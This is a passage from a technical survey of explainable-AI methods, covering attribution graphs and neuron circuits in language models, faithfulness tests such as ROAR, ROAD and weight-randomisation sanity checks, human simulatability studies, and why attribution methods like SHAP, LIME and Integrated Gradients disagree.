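The coefficient ρ is the component's relevance divided by its activation. RelP uses CP-LRP's rules for attention and normalisation and halves the relevance at gates. Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

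The main test of RelP used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with those from activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Users also have to choose suitable propagation rules for each type of model.

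### The Texas circuit in ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because circuits made of neurons seemed too large to interpret. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 sparse features accounted for most of a small model's performance on matching verbs to subjects, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by using the MLP's outputs instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. On Llama 3.1 8B, switching to these activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse features.

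They then repeated the Dallas case on the chat version of the same model. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Haiku, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The resemblance is weak evidence, since the researchers already knew which groups to look for. Their interventions are stronger evidence. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

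This approach needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction errors, but 257 neurons are still too many for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates the grouping of neurons and uses a language model to summarise what each group does.

### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) attributes an answer to components without a second prompt for comparison. It starts with the vector that the model uses to score the answer token and passes it backward through the network. A component's score measures how well its output aligns with the vector that arrives there. At each attention head, half of the weight goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, so the method, unlike RelP, gives credit for where the model attended. It uses AttnLRP's softmax rule to do this, so it does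 not conserve relevance.

In a test with long passages, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. When the task was to name the recipient, its scores for 1,024 attention heads had a 0.80 correlation with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect and are therefore ranked mostly by noise.

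The evidence that the new method ranks components better than other methods is mixed. It did best by a wide margin on factual sentences, but on the recipient task it scored 86.9 in total, compared with 92.9 for ranking attention heads by activation size. The component tests did not include RelP.

### Do circuits carry over to other prompts?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks in five models. They compared RelP with a method based on Integrated Gradients, both for circuits of neurons and for circuits of larger components. They measured reuse, which is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also appears in at least half of the circuits for the same task. They also measured the specificity gap, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they disable its own shared circuit than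 when they disable another task's.

| Circuit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated Gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated Gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The larger components recur across prompts, but mostly because every task needs them. Neuron circuits are specific to a task but differ greatly between prompts. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

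This variation is a reason not to assume that the Dallas graph describes how a model answers every question about capitals, but it is not a fault in an explanation of one prompt. Disagreement between methods is a more serious problem. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either, and their circuits of larger components shared 23%. At least one of the methods must therefore be missing components that matter or including some that do not.

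### What a graph adds to a heat map

An attribution graph is a local post-hoc explanation because it explains one output for one prompt, and building it does not change the original model. But it depends on information from outside the prompt, since the transcoder learns its features from a large collection of text and people name those features using other examples. Like LIME, the method explains a model through a substitute, but a transcoder has to imitate every MLP layer, while LIME's surrogate imitates only the output.

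Attribution graphs also lack implementation invariance by design. A network that reaches "Austin" through "Texas" and one that has memorised the answer should receive different graphs, even if they always give the same answers. This makes graphs more useful than heat maps for showing how a model reached an answer.

An attribution graph takes more work than a heat map, which may need only one backward pass. Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, and then someone has to interpret the features and test the result. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made graphs easier to generate for popular open models, and researchers have since extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that also takes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for 32 MLPs in the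 image generator FLUX.1. When the transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs, without error terms, the generator still produced qualitatively the same images from the same prompts.

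## How explanations are tested, on models and with people

Researchers test whether an explanation matches the model, whether a person can use it to predict the model's output, and whether it improves the person's decisions. An explanation that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on the others. A list of 200 neurons may match the model closely but be useless to a doctor. A tidy heat map may persuade the same doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. Most tests check only the match with the model, because such tests run automatically and need no participants.

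### Deletion and insertion

Removing almost any features will eventually lower a model's output, so a deletion test needs something to compare the fall with. A common solution is to run the test twice, once removing the most relevant features first and once removing the least relevant first. Suppose a model with three input features gives these outputs:

| Features removed | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Gap |
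|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The average gap over the four points is 0.25. Random rankings would average zero, and the reversed ranking would score −0.25. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on Wikipedia text came from a test of this kind.

The insertion test starts with all features removed and adds them back, most relevant first. If it uses the same replacement values, its inputs are those of the right-hand run in reverse order, so the outputs here are 0.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. A fast rise counts in the explanation's favour.

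For text, researchers often test a selected set of words instead of a full ranking. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when they remove those words, and sufficiency is how much it falls when they keep only those words. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. If the set contains only the most relevant feature in the table, its comprehensiveness is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and its sufficiency is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− apply the same idea to graphs.

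These two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Take a model that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both on, or if x3 and x4 are both on, and explain it with all four switches on:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| x1 and x3 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

The first pair guarantees the output, but the model can also produce the output without it. Removing the second pair breaks both routes to the output, though that pair can't produce the output by itself.

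Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the same kind of reversal can occur between either of these measures and infidelity, which compares the scores with the measured effects of changing the input:

infidelity = average of ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, I is the change subtracted from the input, and lower values are better. The result depends on which changes go into the average. For the two-switch model at (1, 1, 1), the leave-one-out scores are 1, 1, 0 and the SHAP values are 1/2, 1/2, 0:

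| Changes tested | Leave-one-out | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One switch off at a time | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two switches off at a time | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of turning off a single input. But they predict that turning off both x1 and x2 will lower the output by 2, when it falls by only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, so the choice between them must depend on the explanation's purpose. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Comprehensiveness seems better suited to an applicant who wants to know what to change, and sufficiency to an auditor who wants to know whether the stated reasons were enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the legal setting justified some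 of its choices but did not settle others.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is also highly sensitive to the value that replaces a removed feature.

### Retraining, and what the gaps give away

A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar and not because it lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore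 held most of the information needed, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method is good, accuracy should fall quickly even after retraining. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, a ranking that put those four last still seemed reasonable, because accuracy fell early anyway. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until informative features were removed.

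The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on all three photograph datasets, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy scores, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. ROAR also measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than the network that the method explained, and if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

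A less obvious but more serious fault is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation marks the object's pixels as important, so the test removes them, and the retrained network infers the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a poor score.

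The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 from only black-and-white masks marking the important pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed areas harder to recognise. They ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when missing pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they dropped it. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

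Changing how the removed pixels were filled in reversed some rankings. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad went from last to first when the most relevant pixels were removed first. The squared and variance versions, which had done well in ROAR, came third and fourth. The photographs were different, so this doesn't directly overturn the ROAR results, but it is a good reason not to repeat "worse than random" as a settled fact about Integrated Gradients.

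### Training the model on the gaps

A different solution is to train the model on altered inputs, so that the inputs used in the test resemble its training data. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains image networks on pictures with missing patches, chosen without regard to the picture or its class, so the gaps don't indicate the class. The test then removes patches and measures how well the attributions rank the resulting drops in output. The benchmark covers 23 attribution methods, and networks designed to be interpretable did better than standard ones.

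Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose the same for language models. They argue that an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the changed input. Ordinary language models fail the validity condition because they learn to predict the next word of complete text, which doesn't prepare them to respond sensibly to a gap.

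Steerling-8B trains on text in which a special mask token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, and it learns to restore the missing ones. To attribute an answer, the method replaces one input token with the mask and records the change in the answer's score. This is a leave-one-out score with a meaningful baseline, because the model has learned to treat the mask as missing information.

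Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its training also forces most of its predictions through named concepts, so this result doesn't measure how much the masking alone reduces performance.

Masking words during training addresses the problem of strange inputs, but not the problem of redundancy. Two interchangeable words would still each score near zero when removed alone. Training a model to fill gaps may even make this worse, since the model can often predict a missing word from its neighbours. The approach also can't be used to check explanations of the many models trained without masking.

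### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. They compare each new heat map with the original for the same input. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned.

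The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM, which the Grad-CAM paper had recommended for extra detail. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. Both methods multiply by the input value, so a handwritten digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the weights are. A person who looked only at the map could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

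A second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, which memorises more than 95% of the training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Here too, gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to relevance propagation. Only DeepLIFT passed among the methods they examined that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. The others, including deep Taylor decomposition and the common alpha-beta settings of LRP, produced maps that depended little on the later layers. On the image network VGG-16, the positive-weight rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

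A small example shows how the information disappears. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. The table follows the relevance when it all starts at the left or the right neuron:

| Layers passed | Started left | Started right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
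| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the starting point has little effect on the result. Negative relevance can prevent this. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works backward through the network, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, it failed like the other methods. The basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, doesn't have the problem.

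Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight-randomisation test can mislead. Several of them had helped develop LRP, but their objections can be checked independently. They covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. On this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

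A method does well on the randomisation test if its maps change when the model's weights are randomised. Pure noise passes this test because two maps of noise differ as much as any two maps. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, so part of their success on the test may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. If randomisation barely changes the network, a faithful explanation should stay nearly the same.

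Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, and their maps highlighted the right object.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the weights are randomised. Their evidence from covering parts of the image has the weakness that Hooker and colleagues found, and blurring especially damages edges, which may favour a method that draws edges. The example of the cat and the spaniel is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve randomisation. A method that draws the same map for both classes can't show a user why the network chose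 one of them.

### Tests with a known answer

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without it, a test can usually show only how one method compares with others. Some researchers therefore build tasks for which they know the correct explanation.

CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, tests explanations on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answers questions such as what colour the small cube is, and the benchmark measures how much of an explanation's relevance falls on the objects the question concerns. Arras and colleagues used it to compare ten methods. The benchmark defines the relevant objects by the question, though, and a network may need to look at the other cubes to decide which one is small.

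FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of images of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The researchers can redraw a bird without its beak and measure how much the beak mattered to the network. Redrawing leaves no grey patch that could itself affect the network's output, so the test comes closer to measuring how the network uses the beak. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

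*XAI-Units* goes further and constructs the models as well as the data, so that their internal mechanisms are known. These mechanisms include features that interact and features that cancel each other out. The two-switch model is a test of the same kind. Its mechanism is fully understood and x3 should clearly score zero, but scores of 1, 1, 0 and 1/2, 1/2, 0 are both defensible. Tests with known answers are best at catching clear errors, such as credit for a feature that the model ignores. They also rely on small or artificial models, and a method that works on cartoon birds may not work on a language model.

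### Can people predict the model?

An explanation that matches the model may still not help a person understand it. Researchers test this by measuring how well people can predict the model's output, which they call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed version of the input.

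SHAP's scores for the two-switch model would pass only part of a counterfactual test. A person could tell from the scores that turning off x3 changes nothing, but not what turning off x1 would do, because the either-switch model has the same scores.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both versions with 32 students, using film reviews and tables of personal data. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, anchors and prototypes, which are similar examples from the training data. Participants predicted the model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations, on examples balanced so that guessing the true label would not work. Only LIME on tables and prototypes in counterfactual tests clearly improved the predictions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Anchors had done better in their inventors' own study, partly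 because participants there could decline to answer.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study of image explanations, with 1,150 participants. It evaluated heat maps using the same kind of prediction test as the later CRAFT study. The heat maps helped participants on the husky-or-wolf and leaf tasks, to very different degrees, but not on pairs of similar classes that the network confuses. Automatic faithfulness scores were poor predictors of which methods helped people.

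HIVE, a study from the same year by Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues, had nearly 1,000 participants judge explanations from Grad-CAM and from networks designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, and they tended to believe even incorrect predictions. In another, they saw explanations for several possible classes and tried to pick the class the network had predicted, but the explanations were too similar for them to do this reliably.

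Language models now often replace human participants, which saves time and money. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. A capable language model may already know how the film review should be classified, so its correct prediction is weak evidence of the explanation's quality and even weaker evidence of what a person would learn from it.

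### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

The most impressive successes of explanation methods are discoveries of faults, such as the finding that a classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the images. These are anecdotes, and people rarely publish the cases in which a method found nothing. Studies with participants usually make the search easier by telling them what to look for, as the black-border study of concept relevance propagation did.

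In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the harder case, where the person using the explanation does not know what the spurious cue is. They planted artificial cues in training images, confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept directions and lists of influential training examples. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the cues, especially those that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heat maps also raised false alarms by pointing to a planted cue in networks that did not rely on it.

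A heat map can show which pixels affected a network's output, but not whether the network relied on the background or on its blur, because both cover the same pixels. This is a serious limit for auditing. An auditor who already suspects the blur can test for it by blurring some pictures, and then hardly needs the heat map.

### Do decisions improve?

Explanations often accompany advice, as when a system recommends a diagnosis and highlights part of a scan. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A doctor who always follows it is also right in 80, and can do better only by overruling more mistakes than correct answers. If the explanations lead the doctor to overrule 15 mistakes and 10 correct answers, the total rises to 85. If they lead the doctor to overrule only 5 mistakes and 10 correct answers, it falls to 75. The explanations therefore have to help the doctor tell good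 advice from bad, which the participants in HIVE could not do.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People with both advice and explanations did better than people with no support, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. Most of that improvement probably comes from the advice, since people with both did only slightly better than people with advice alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain from explanations may be smaller still.

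Haag also found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. So there is little evidence so far that replacing a SHAP chart with a counterfactual improves decisions, although 27 articles divided among several types could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ran a larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this last comparison exploratory. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models. The gain is also relative to people with no AI, so it doesn't isolate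 the effect of the explanation as Haag's second comparison does. An explanation from a generative model is often just text the model writes, which need not match its computation.

In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. This would be expected if people often overrule good advice or accept bad advice.

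Explanations help people more on some tasks than on others, and averaging across tasks hides this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation made people better at detecting deceptive text, but they hardly helped people judge the sentiment of a text. The paper attributes the weak result to the explanations adding almost nothing to what participants already knew. As a simple precaution, it suggests running a pilot without explanations and then choosing ones that supply what people lack.

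The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Some studies found that explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong, a useful effect that would look like a failure if a survey measured only average trust.

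Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions. Of the 80 participants who saw only the predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw either persuasive kind.

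## How the methods' assumptions and outputs compare, and why they disagree

For the same prediction, SHAP produces a list of numbers, an anchor is a rule, and a counterfactual is an altered input. These can seem to contradict each other because each method answers a different question and treats absent features differently. In the table below, a run is one calculation of the model's output, and a pass is one backward pass through the network.

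| Method | Access needed | What "absent" means | Output | Guarantee | Cost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Inputs and outputs | Set to a baseline value | Score per feature | Exact effect of each removal | One run per feature | What happens if only this feature goes? |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Word deleted or patch greyed out | Score per feature | None | Often thousands of runs | Which simple linear model fits best near this input? |
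| SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Set to baseline or data values | Score per feature | Completeness | Often thousands of runs | What is each feature's fair share of the change from the baseline? |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Nothing is removed | Score per feature | Exact for tiny changes | One pass | How does the output respond to a tiny change? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Set to a baseline value | Score per feature | Completeness, implementation invariance | Usually 20 to 300 passes | What does each feature add on the way from the baseline? |
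| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | Nothing is removed | Coarse heat map | None for most networks | One pass | Which regions support this class? |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and activations | Nothing is removed | Score per feature or neuron | Conservation, under some rules | One pass | How does the score divide on its way back through the network? |
| Anchors | Inputs and outputs | Drawn at random | If-then rule | Minimum precision on generated copies, at a stated confidence | Many runs | Which conditions usually keep the prediction the same? |
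| Sufficient sets | Whole network | Free to vary within a range | Set of features | Proof for that range | Seconds to hours | Which features guarantee the prediction? |
| Counterfactuals | Inputs and outputs; gradients help | Nothing is removed | Altered input | The altered input gets the other prediction | One search | What change would flip the prediction? |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Nothing is removed | Sensitivity per concept | None | One pass per picture, plus training the direction | Would more of this concept raise the score? |
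| Concept relevance propagation | Weights and activations | Other units masked on the way back | Heat map per unit | As for relevance propagation | One pass per unit | Where did this unit contribute, and how much? |
| GNNExplainer | Gradients | Edge weight near zero | Subgraph | None | One optimisation | Which small subgraph preserves the prediction? |
| SubgraphX | Inputs and outputs | Node features set to zero | Connected subgraph | None | About a minute for a molecule | Which connected piece contributes most? |
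| Attribution graphs | Weights, activations and a transcoder | Nothing is removed | Graph of internal steps | Edges into a feature sum to its input | Training a transcoder, then work by hand | Through which steps did the model reach its output? |

The guarantees differ in strength. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, an anchor's precision is a statistical estimate, and a verifier's proof holds without exception within its range.

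Access to the model often limits the choice of method before anyone compares assumptions, because someone who can only query a company's server must use a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

### The answers for the two-switch model

The next table collects the results for the two-switch model at (1, 1, 1) and adds those for the either-switch model. Methods that need a baseline use all zeros.

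| Method | Two-switch | Either-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| SHAP | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Relevance propagation, positive-weight rule | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 or 1/2, 1/2, 0, depending on how the network computes the function |
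| Anchor | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 1, or x2 = 1 |
| Minimal sufficient set | {x1, x2} | {x1}, or {x2} |
| Smallest change that flips the answer | Turn off x1, or turn off x2 | Turn off both |

Every entry in the two-switch column is correct, but the methods compute different things. Leave-one-out gives each switch a score of 1, the loss from turning off that switch alone. SHAP gives each switch 1/2, an equal share of the output the two switches produce together. These scores don't conflict because they measure different quantities. The anchor and the sufficient set give the condition that keeps the answer at "yes", and either of the two single changes turns it to "no".

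The −1/3 that x3 gets when relevance propagation spreads the constant term over the inputs is wrong. The credit that x3 can get from conditional Shapley values is at least meaningful, because it reflects the information x3 carries about x2.

The either-switch column shows what each kind of answer leaves out. Unlike SHAP's scores, the smallest changes distinguish the two models, but they would not help someone rank forty features by size of effect.

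### Five choices behind an additive score

Even methods that all return one number per feature can disagree. Sarpong and Commey trace this to five choices, though no single method has to make all of them. The two-switch model shows the effect of each:

| Choice | What it settles | Two settings and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The output when only some features are known | Ignoring correlations: 3/8, 3/8, 0. Using them, when x3 copies x2: 5/12, 1/6, 1/6 |
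| Reference | The input for comparison | (0, 0, 0): 1/2, 1/2, 0. (1, 0, 0): 0, 1, 0 |
| Path | The route from reference to input | Straight line: 1/2, 1/2, 0. x1 first: 0, 1, 0 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count, and how much | LIME with a very wide kernel: 1/2, 1/2, 0. Very narrow: 1, 1, 0 |
| Conservation rule | How a neuron's relevance divides among its inputs | Positive-weight rule: 1/2, 1/2, 0. Epsilon rule: 1, 1, 0, with −1 for the constant |

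Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that a score means little unless its author states them. They advise first checking that two disagreeing methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare the methods' value functions and baselines, and to measure each method's sampling error against a longer run. A disagreement is worth reporting only if it remains after these checks.

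They also argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices, which is slightly too strong. If a model adds up separate effects of its features, leave-one-out, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores for the same baseline. A difference between their exact scores therefore shows that features interact, and its direction can hint at the kind of interaction. For example, SHAP's scores sum to 1 for both toy models, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 2 when both switches are necessary and to 0 when either is enough.

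*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to two causes: how a method masks absent features and how it counts interactions. It looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. It also notes that correlated features can cause disagreement even where no features interact.

Several methods fall outside the five-choice scheme because they do not divide an output among input features. Sarpong and Commey treat anchors as a borderline case and exclude counterfactuals, concepts and the study of a network's internal circuits, which includes attribution graphs. Sufficient sets and subgraphs don't fit either. These methods still require other choices, such as the allowed range for a sufficient set, the distance measure for a counterfactual, the example pictures for TCAV and the transcoder for an attribution graph.

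### How often practitioners meet disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare raw scores across methods and instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

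The researchers based six measures on these habits. For example, one explanation of a loan decision might rank income first, debt second and age third, while another swaps income and debt. The two might also differ on whether income counted for or against the applicant.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features in common | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Common features in the same position | 1/3 |
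| Sign agreement | Common features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Common features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking | 0.5 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data were records of 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 German loan applications, news sentences and ImageNet photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and tree ensembles to neural networks.

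For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants, meaning that one ranking partly reversed the other. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Some less strict measures, such as one that gives credit for near misses in rank, showed slightly less disagreement.

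In the tabular results, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The five choices help explain this pattern. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second multiplies sensitivity by how far a feature is from zero or another baseline. These can rank features differently even for a linear model. For 3x1 + x2 at (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x1 first, while gradient times input is (3, 5), which ranks x2 first. Both rankings are correct, but they will seem to conflict to a data scientist who treats them as rival estimates of "importance".

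Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 practitioners and researchers five pairs selected for strong disagreement. Twelve of the participants had also taken part in the earlier interviews. Participants who saw a disagreement could pick either explanation or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, but plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness.

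Fourteen of the 25 participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with better documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on rules of thumb or were unsure, refers to 12 of these 14, not all 25.

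Choosing whatever most methods agree on is risky. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model that lets developers control how much explainers disagree about it. Agreement can therefore reflect how the model was trained, and it is weak evidence that the explainers are right. Methods can also make the same mistake. In the either-switch model, leave-one-out and gradient times input both give each switch a score of zero.

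### Different models behind the same predictions

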